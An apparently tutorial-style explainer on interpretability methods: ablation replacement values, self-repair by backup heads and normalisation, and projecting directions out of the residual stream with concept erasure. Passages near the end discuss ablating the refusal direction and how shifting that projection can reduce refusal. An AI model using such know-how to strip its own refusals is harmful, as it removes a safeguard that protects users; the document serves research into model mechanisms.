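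A good constant is easier to find when the task is narrow. Every prompt in the names task calls for a name, so a head that only detects this would write much the same vector each time. The best constant can copy that vector, and the head's score will be close to zero. Optimal ablation therefore depends on the choice of inputs, as mean ablation does. Spoofing may also contribute to the gap, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because every constant may convey some information about the input to later layers.

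Li and Janson's strongest supporting evidence comes from circuits. Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for the names task and the years task. When Li and Janson searched automatically for better ones, they found circuits for the names task that had no more connections than the hand-made circuit and a loss gap 84–85% lower when the excluded parts were replaced using mean, resample or counterfactual ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower. They argue that people who understood the mechanism in detail probably did find the important components, so the older methods must have been penalising the hand-made circuits for spoofing. This is plausible, but the same numbers would result if fitted constants can compensate for missing parts, because that would shrink the difference between a good circuit and a mediocre one.

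It is safest to read the optimal gap as a lower bound on the damage that any total ablation of the component would do on those inputs. A large gap is strong evidence that the component carries information the rest of the model needs. A small gap alongside a large zero-ablation effect suggests that the component mainly supplies a constant.

### Where the choice changes the result

The replacement value can decide whether a circuit passes a sufficiency test. Researchers found a set of components in the language model Pythia 2.8B that lets it identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit still works when mean ablation removes the connections outside it, but its accuracy falls to zero with resample ablation. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a model with no information about the athlete scores about that under mean ablation. Resampling pushes accuracy below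 chance because it supplies evidence for a particular other sport. The choice matters much less for testing necessity here, because ablating the circuit itself destroys performance with either method. The researchers were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, and their conclusion about the location still holds.

A good search algorithm can also score badly if it uses a different kind of ablation from the one that defined the correct circuit. Some tests of circuit discovery use tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program, so the correct circuit is supposedly known too. One such test defined the correct circuit as the connections the model needs under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with resample ablation. Resampling preserves information that is the same on every input, so the algorithms could not detect that the model needed the connections carrying it.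 Three algorithms scored fairly poorly. A reanalysis then defined the correct circuit by resample ablation and also made two of the algorithms ablate connections instead of whole components. With these changes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zero and mean ablation gave very different results in an experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The experiment measured a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 12 that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. On 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token, zeroing one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. Mean-ablating any single head in the layer changed the activation by at most about 14%.

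The small effect of mean ablation is weak evidence that the 57% was an artefact of forcing the head to an unnatural value, because the covariance formula predicts a small effect even if the head really drives the feature. A sparse autoencoder reads each feature from the activation with fixed weights, so w is nearly constant, and the reference inputs were also the test inputs. If the readout were strictly linear, the effect averaged over the same positions as the mean would have to be zero. The readout isn't strictly linear, because an MLP layer follows the head and the autoencoder sets weak features to zero. This may be why another feature fell by about 30% under both methods when a different head was ablated. Using a mean over similar sequences with no repeated token would be a much better test of whether the first head signals a repeat.

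In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared the effects of two replacement values to learn what a layer contributes. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt of similar difficulty, and separately with zero. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they took the first MLP layer's output from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the predicted next tokens. Over 500 factual prompts, the squared change in the logit difference was 2.31 times as large when they swapped this layer's output as when they zeroed it. They infer that the layer passes on content, particularly the kind of fact the prompt is about, and that wrong content disrupts the prediction more than missing content does.

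They also report that the layer ranked first of 24 attention and MLP layers when they swapped outputs but ninth under zero ablation. This difference probably comes more from the measure than from the replacement. The ninth place appears to be based on the average drop in the logit difference, in which rises and falls cancel. When measured by squared change, the layer also ranked first under zero and mean ablation. Swapping its output did more harm than either kind of deletion, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between zero and the mean.

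### Where it makes little difference

Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result when the mean is nearly zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of seven language models that respond to grammatical errors. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they chose the 1% of units (single channels of the residual stream at particular layers) whose activity best separated correct from incorrect sentences. They then ablated these units and measured how often the model still gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

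Across phenomena, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. In the five models, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods replaced activations with almost the same value. GPT-2's means were often clearly different from zero. It is unclear whether Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave each unit its own mean or used one mean for all of them. If they used one mean, we can learn even less from the experiment about ordinary mean ablation.

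The choice of replacement value affected the comparison with random units more than the main result. Zeroing the chosen units lowered performance by 7.61 percentage points on average, and zeroing random units lowered it by 1.68. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The gap between chosen and random units therefore shrank from about 6 points to 2. Since the replacement values barely differed in five of the models, most of this change presumably came from the other two.

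In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested a harsher case. They ablated randomly chosen channels of the attention heads' outputs, before the output projection, in steps of 10% until none were left. They replaced each channel's value with zero, its mean, a resampled value or its most common value. Before ablation, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of the channels ablated, its accuracy was 51% using the most common values, 50% using means, 48% using zeros and between 18% and 27% using resampled values.

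Most of the channels had values spread symmetrically around zero, which explains why the three constants did about equally well. Resampling did poorly partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, which is more disruptive than using the output on a similar prompt. But in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the channels were ablated.

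These cases suggest checking, before an experiment, how much of the average squared length of a component's output comes from its mean. That average is the squared length of the mean plus the average squared length of the variation around it. If the mean's share is tiny, zero and mean ablation will usually agree, though a small mean can still matter if later layers are very sensitive to it. If the share is large, the two methods test different things, and running both shows how much of the effect comes from removing the mean. Even when they agree, resampling may give a different result, because a resampled value differs from the mean even when the mean is zero.

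### Matching the value to the question

No replacement value is right for every purpose, and scores obtained with different values shouldn't be compared with each other. The table lists a reasonable choice for each common question.

| Question | Replacement value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still work if the component contributes nothing at all? | Zero | The effect may come from a missing constant |
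| Can a smaller model do without the component if it may keep a constant in its place? | Mean or optimal | The constant may not suit other kinds of text |
| What does the model need for the whole task, including recognising the kind of task? | Zero, or the mean over general text | Many components that serve every task will score highly |
| Given the kind of task, which components carry the details that decide the answer? | Mean over matched prompts, by position | Signals that are the same on every reference prompt go undetected |
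| Which components carry one particular piece of information? | Counterfactual | The pairs may differ in other ways, or be impossible to write |
| How easily does wrong content from this component mislead later layers? | Resample | The score mixes lost information with false information |
| How much harm is unavoidable once the component's information is gone? | Optimal, fitted on separate inputs | The constant may patch over the loss |

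## How the rest of the model compensates for a removed part

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating a component can have a much smaller effect than the component's own contribution would suggest. On the names task, GPT-2 small relies mainly on three attention heads, known as name movers, to copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight other heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Wang and colleagues, who discovered this behaviour, had called those heads backup name movers.

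Ablating a component may have little effect because the component was redundant, or because later components changed their outputs once it was gone. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the component did nothing.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the response of the later parts by comparing two changes. Each is the value in the ablated run minus the value in the intact run:

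self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

The logit is for the correct next token. If nothing after the component responded to its removal, the two changes would be equal.

Suppose that a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has none, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. The same head could also give other results:

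| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair, so the head looks idle |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection, so removing the head helps |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later parts do worse without the head |

Repair and breakage can occur in the same run, and the formula gives only the balance between them.

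The self-repair measure also misses redundancy among components that have no direct effect on the logit. Suppose two early heads each write 1 when a name repeats, and a later layer outputs the smaller of 1 and their sum. Zeroing either head leaves the later layer's output at 1, so the logit doesn't change. The zeroed head had no direct effect, so measured self-repair is also zero. Each head can replace the other without any other component changing its output.

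### Early measurements

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation for whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the model's top prediction. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance.

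Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads, which is less drastic than removing a whole layer, and used ordinary text, which is broader than factual prompts. They ran a million tokens through GPT-2 and Pythia models and fewer through larger models such as Llama-7B. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between heads in the same layer.

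The effects varied even more between individual tokens. Removing the same head could lower the correct logit by more than the head's direct effect on one token and raise it on another. No simple correction, such as multiplying every late head's ablation score by a fixed factor, would recover the direct effects. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is a smaller problem for circuit discovery than it seems, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

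### Backup heads and copy suppression

Some heads lower the logits of words that earlier components predict, and they compensate for the removal of those components by lowering the logits less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that does this to words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. To test this account, they deleted everything the head does except this pattern, and 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained across a broad sample of web text.

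On the names task, this head is one of two that lower the logit of the correct name. When the name movers predict "Mary", both heads suppress "Mary". Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the two heads lower Mary's logit less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were ablated.

Backup heads raise the logit of the name they attend to, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it more strongly. It is unclear what signal normally reduces their attention. McDougall and colleagues took the outputs of the name movers and the layer-10 head and removed the direction that raises the right name's logit. Most backup heads hardly changed, so the signal must lie mainly in other directions.

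### Neurons that erase earlier output

MLP neurons can cause self-repair in much the same way as copy suppression. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. If a researcher zeroes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is 0.7, although the neuron never supported the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

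A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out. The neurons responsible for the repair varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't expect the repairing neurons found on one set of prompts to be the same on another.

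### Normalisation

Even a head with no later components to respond to it can show self-repair. If removing the head shortens the residual stream, the divisor in the final normalisation falls from S to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Writing ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the intact divisor,

ablated logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the intact logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

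Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

With a logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the change is

0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31

instead of −0.5. The first term is the existing logit, amplified by 2%, and it offsets much of the loss.

The stream usually gets shorter because a head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. The size of this effect depends partly on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

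The formula also holds for a logit difference, but this is usually much smaller than a logit, so the same ratio adds less to it. Wang and colleagues' average logit difference on the names task was 3.56, so a ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation is responsible for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they warn against treating this as a precise figure. For tokens where the head's direct effect was high, they divided the repair due to normalisation by that direct effect, capped each result between 0% and 100%, and took the average. Without the cap and the restriction to high-effect tokens, the averages were too extreme to interpret. The method also measures a share of the direct effect, which differs from a share of the repair. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair.

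Normalisation explains only a small part of the compensation on the names task. Gong and colleagues reran their ablations with the divisors frozen at their values in the intact model. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero. Freezing the divisors therefore made the backup heads easier to identify.

### Is it a response to damage?

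The early experiments used models from 2023 or before. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested four models from 2024 with 7–9 billion parameters. They argue that the compensating parts already work against the ablated part in the intact model, rather than switching on after the ablation.

The models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved the core's signal in steps along a scale λ rather than deleting it. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the other statement in the pair, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. At each step they measured how much other directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right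 verdict.

If a part switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16, so the formula gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 at the halfway point. Neutralising the core therefore produces 1.16 of apparent repair, even though the neuron's contribution still counts against the right answer. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope. As the core's signal fell, the contribution rose in 52 of these and fell in the other 16. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well.

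This could explain some of the noise in earlier results, because zero ablation corresponds to a different λ for each prompt. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway value is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement puts it at λ = −2, well past its value on the false one. On the false statement, zero is at λ = 2, which exaggerates the correct signal. The two ablations would therefore produce opposite responses, although someone who thought of both as simply removing the neuron would expect similar ones.

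The evidence on the names task fits this account. The backup heads already had a combined direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. That effect grew as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task and found that the contributions of seven rose linearly as the signal fell.

Their claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair is still too strong. They tested true-or-false verdicts at one token and chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. A straight line also describes how much a part responds but doesn't explain how. They report that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, but they were swapping the core's value. Swapping needn't shorten the stream as deletion tends to, so this figure may not hold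 for deletion.

Layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they scaled the previous layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the model. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the opposition.

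### Why models might repair themselves

Language models don't lose attention heads in normal use, so it is odd that training should produce any protection against losing them. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and a model that regularly loses parts of its computation during training would perform better with backups.

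Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. Dropout may still strengthen some kinds of repair. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but those models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. By contrast, the layer-by-layer correction was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which both have dropout in their designs. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would reward backups even without dropout, but nobody has tested this.

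Another idea, called iterative inference, is that the residual stream holds a provisional prediction and each layer tends to reduce its remaining error. If one head fails to copy the name, a later head with the same ability can correct the error. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. They also found heads that write less of their usual output when the stream they read already contains it.

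But they also list evidence against step-by-step refinement. The model doesn't seem to compensate when induction heads, or heads that attend to the previous token, are removed. Some circuits also depend on particular heads acting in a particular order, which makes it harder for a later layer to fill in. Step-by-step refinement may therefore describe only the tasks that several layers can do.

A simpler possibility is that much self-repair is a side effect of mechanisms with other uses. Normalisation is part of the model's design, and copy suppression makes predictions more accurate on ordinary text. The four models already had the straight-line responses before they were trained to follow instructions. This explanation is convincing for normalisation and copy suppression, but less so for backup heads, because it doesn't explain why several heads learned to copy names.

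Self-repair also differs from recovering from a damaged prompt, although the two may be related. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small models on undamaged number sequences and found that they could often continue a sequence after some of its numbers were corrupted. Removing all eight heads in a layer left this ability largely intact on average, but the average may hide a layer that mattered. The result shows that models can tolerate damage they never encountered in training.

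### How to look for repair

The easiest check is to compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. If the total is clearly smaller, something has compensated. If they are equal, compensation may still have occurred. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and another 0.3 through a later head that reads its output. Without compensation, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.8. If other components make up 0.3, the logit falls by only 0.5, which equals the direct effect, so the formula gives a self-repair of zero. Averaging over prompts can also hide repair, so it helps to plot the two effects for each prompt.

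To test whether a later component compensates for an ablated one, a researcher can repeat the ablation while freezing the later component's output at its value from the intact run. If performance falls further, the later component's response was helping. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backup heads this way, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The heads' direct effect had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so parts of the model after these heads probably compensated for the freezing too. Freezing eight heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' own method lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

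A frozen output can also carry information from the removed component. In the toy model with components A, B and C, B adds half of A's output. Zeroing A leaves a logit difference of 1, but freezing B at its intact value raises this to 2. The increase occurs because B's frozen output restores the part of A's influence that passed through B, not because B compensates for the loss of A. If a component both passes on a signal and compensates for its loss, freezing measures only the net result.

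Joint ablation tests for redundancy directly. If two components contribute independently, removing both should reduce performance by the sum of the two separate drops. A larger drop suggests that each compensates when the other is removed. For the three name movers and eight backup heads, the joint drop was 1.9 times the sum of the individual ones. This comparison needs a metric such as the logit difference, because accuracy can make heads whose contributions simply add look like backups for each other. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and two independent heads add 3 each. Removing either leaves 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −2, so it is wrong.

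Researchers can also easily choose the wrong group. Removing the three name movers together had little effect because the backup heads were still there. Trying every combination is slow, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and many more larger groups. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by measuring each remaining head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups specifically for the name movers.

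The method worked less well elsewhere. Across 12 further tests, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair measured by freezing. In eight other models, the heads it chose helped complete a circuit more than random heads did, but they helped more than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

The way a group of heads is chosen can also guarantee the result. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 sets of two or more heads that produced a target effect when removed together, though no head in any set did so alone. But the search built a larger set only when no single head was enough, so every larger set had to fit this pattern. Restoring heads gives better evidence that the damage was spread across several of them. With the heads removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly.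 Restoring the most helpful single head raised this to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8.

Redundancy can change during training, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found for two heads in Pythia-14M that help interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end, removing one of them did almost as much damage as removing both. The heads are in the same layer and don't receive each other's output, so removing one could not have changed what the other did.

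Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits in four models that process whether something is alive, removed each circuit and repeated the search. The best replacement circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. The search could have missed a backup that is spread thinly across many connections or that works only on other kinds of text.

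## Projecting a direction out of the residual stream

Many components can write the same information to the residual stream, and many can read it, so ablating them one at a time may reveal little. Direction ablation instead projects a direction out of the residual stream itself. It can therefore test whether a model's verdict on a film review depends on its representation of the review's sentiment, regardless of which heads and layers computed it.

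### The projection formula

A direction is a vector r of length 1 with as many entries as the residual stream. For a stream vector x, the dot product r·x is a single number, the projection, which measures how far x extends along r. Direction ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the projection of x onto r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3r, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves x' = (3.2, −2.4). The new projection is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so x' has no component along r. The second channel changes from 0 to −2.4 because r has nonzero components in both channels. If r were (1, 0), the formula would only set the first channel to zero.

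The vector's length falls from 5 to 4, because Pythagoras' theorem gives a remaining squared length of 25 − 9 = 16. The model normalises the stream before each component takes it as input, so the part that remains is about 25% larger in that input than it was before the projection.

Replacing r with −r in the formula doesn't change the result, so ablating a "positive sentiment" direction also removes negative sentiment along the same line. The formula also requires r to have length 1. Using (1.2, 1.6) without rescaling it would subtract (7.2, 9.6), four times the correct amount.

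### One layer or every layer

Suppose a later component writes (1, 1) to the stream after the ablation. The total becomes (4.2, −1.4), and its projection onto r is 1.4. Researchers therefore usually repeat the projection throughout the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied it at every token position, before the attention and MLP blocks in every layer, so that no component could read anything along r.

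Unlike projecting a direction out, adding one requires intervening at only a single layer, because the added vector stays in the residual stream for later components to read. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) follows Arditi and colleagues in adding the vector this way.

Whether the restored 1.4 matters depends on when the component writes (1, 1). If it does so on every input, it restores only a constant, which carries no information. But if it reads the same information from another direction, and so writes (1, 1) only on some inputs, it restores that information too.

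A projection at a single layer therefore tests only whether later components depend on what the stream holds along r at that point. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, intervened at one layer near the middle of each model, at all token positions. Later layers compute everything from the stream at that layer, so they can recover the deleted information only if other directions also hold it. If the behaviour changes, the researcher also learns roughly where the model uses the direction. If the behaviour doesn't change, later layers may have rebuilt the information, or earlier layers may already have used it.

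Projecting at every layer prevents both of these escapes, but it no longer shows where in the model the direction matters. It is also a larger intervention, because it deletes everything that any component writes along r, for whatever purpose. Researchers typically estimate r at one layer and remove it from all of them, which assumes that the direction has the same role throughout the model.

### Estimating a direction from two sets of prompts

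Researchers usually estimate the direction r as a difference in means. They run the model on two sets of prompts, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, average the vectors within each set and subtract one average from the other. They then divide the result by its length to get r.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using short film reviews built from a template. Each review contained either a positive adjective and verb or a negative adjective and verb, and they recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The reviews were otherwise identical, so the subtraction cancelled most of what was unrelated to sentiment.

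The direction changes if the two sets of prompts also differ in something other than sentiment. Suppose one channel holds +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and another holds 3 for long reviews and 0 for short ones. If both sets have the same mix of lengths, the difference in means is (2, 0), which reflects only sentiment. If all the positive reviews are long and all the negative ones are short, the difference is (2, 3), which reflects length more than sentiment. Projecting out this direction would partly test whether the model uses length, although the researcher would probably still call it the sentiment direction.

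A single direction can also miss variation within a set of activations. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that shifting activations by the difference in means is the ideal way to turn one set into another only if both sets have the same shape. They found that activations for a single concept can form several clusters. They controlled behaviour better by giving each cluster its own shift and blending the shifts according to the input than by using one shift for all inputs. Their experiments added directions instead of removing them, but clusters are a problem for removal too.

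For example, suppose prompts without some concept have activations at (0, 0), while half of the prompts with it have activations at (2, 0) and half at (0, 2). The difference in means is (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves the two clusters to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is now (0, 0), the same as for the prompts without the concept, but each cluster is still easy to tell apart from those prompts.

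### Separating the sets and affecting the model

A direction can separate two sets of inputs perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 1) on positive reviews and (−1, −1) on negative ones, and later components read only the first coordinate. The direction (0, 1) separates the reviews without error, but projecting it out doesn't change the model's output.

Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction. Besides taking the difference in means, they trained a linear probe, split the activations into two clusters (k-means), and found the direction in which the activations varied most (principal component analysis, or PCA). The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction with the largest effect on the model's output. They measured each direction's effect by counterfactual ablation,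 replacing the activations' projection onto that direction with the projection from a matched review of the opposite sentiment.

| Method | Accuracy at classifying words, GPT-2 small | Predictions flipped on template reviews, Pythia-1.4b | Predictions flipped on real reviews, Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
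| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | – | 0% | 0.6% |

The probe was best at classifying words, but on real reviews the DAS direction flipped about three times as many predictions. In GPT-2 small, the directions from DAS and the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. About a quarter of each direction's squared length is therefore perpendicular to the other (1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.24).

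DAS had an advantage because it was trained on the effect that the test measures. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push activations to values the model never normally produces. Its results on real reviews were worse when it used two or three directions instead of one. All five directions still had a far larger effect than a random one, so each captured at least some of what the model uses.

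### Probes and concept erasure

A linear probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with a learned weight vector. Projecting out that vector guarantees only that this probe stops working. Suppose the two sets' averages differ by (5, 0) and the probe's weights point along (0.6, 0.8). By the calculation above, the projection leaves a difference of (3.2, −2.4), which is four-fifths as long as the original, so a second probe can still tell the sets apart.

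Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method used in amnesic probing, repeatedly trains a new linear probe and projects out the direction it uses. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran 35 rounds on word embeddings to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85% accuracy.

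Each round of projection removes more of the vector, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated rounds would eventually shrink the representation to zero. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds on BERT to remove part-of-speech information. This deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. When so much has been removed, a drop in performance is weak evidence that the model relied on parts of speech.

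For two classes, projecting out the difference in means achieves linear erasure in one step. If d is the difference and r is the unit vector along it, then d − r(r·d) = 0, so the two averages become equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that equal class averages are necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, which means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation, for any convex loss, including the standard ones. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this projection on word embeddings. They found that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less, but they caution that outliers can distort the averages.

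The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) together have the same average as the other prompts, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a neuron computing max(0, first channel − second channel) outputs 2 for the cluster at (1, −1) and 0 for everything else, and a second neuron can detect the other cluster. The guarantee also concerns loss, not accuracy. If the two sets of prompts are the same size, a cutoff of 0.5 on the first channel would still classify three-quarters of the prompts correctly.

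Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method Belrose and colleagues propose, equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. Writing μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together, the formula for two classes becomes

x' = x − d × [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d]

Like a projection, LEACE subtracts a multiple of d from x. The multiple depends on how the channels vary together, and it is zero when x equals μ, so the overall average is unchanged. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations, LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

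These small edits made it practical to erase a concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, using activations computed with all the earlier edits applied. Fitting every edit on the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left the loss at 0.69. An older method, which doesn't preserve the average or account for correlations between channels, raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues infer that the older method would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

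LEACE may also exaggerate how much a model relies on the erased information. The LEACE paper tested four Pythia models, and in three of them scrubbing raised the loss above that of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that had only lost information could still use those frequencies, so some of the increase in loss presumably came from disrupting later layers.

Their single-layer tests on BERT also confirm that the layer where probes read information best is not necessarily the layer where it matters most. Erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, though earlier work had found that probes read it best from earlier layers.

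### Zero or a reference mean

Projecting to zero is the directional form of zero ablation, and it has the same weakness. The stream's projection onto r may never be near zero in normal use. The alternative is to set it to a reference value c, usually an average over some set of prompts:

x' = x − r(r·x) + cr

With c = 2, the earlier example gives (3.2, −2.4) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.4, −0.8). The projection is now 2, and the vector has moved a distance of 1 instead of 3.

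The effect of setting the projection to zero depends on where zero lies relative to the model's usual projections. Suppose the average projection is 1 on prompts a model answers and 5 on prompts it refuses. Zero is just below the average for answered prompts, so setting the projection to zero should reduce refusal. If the averages were −7 and −3, the difference between them would be the same, but zero would be above the average for refused prompts, so removing the direction might increase refusal. If they were 41 and 45, zero would be far from any projection the model normally produces.

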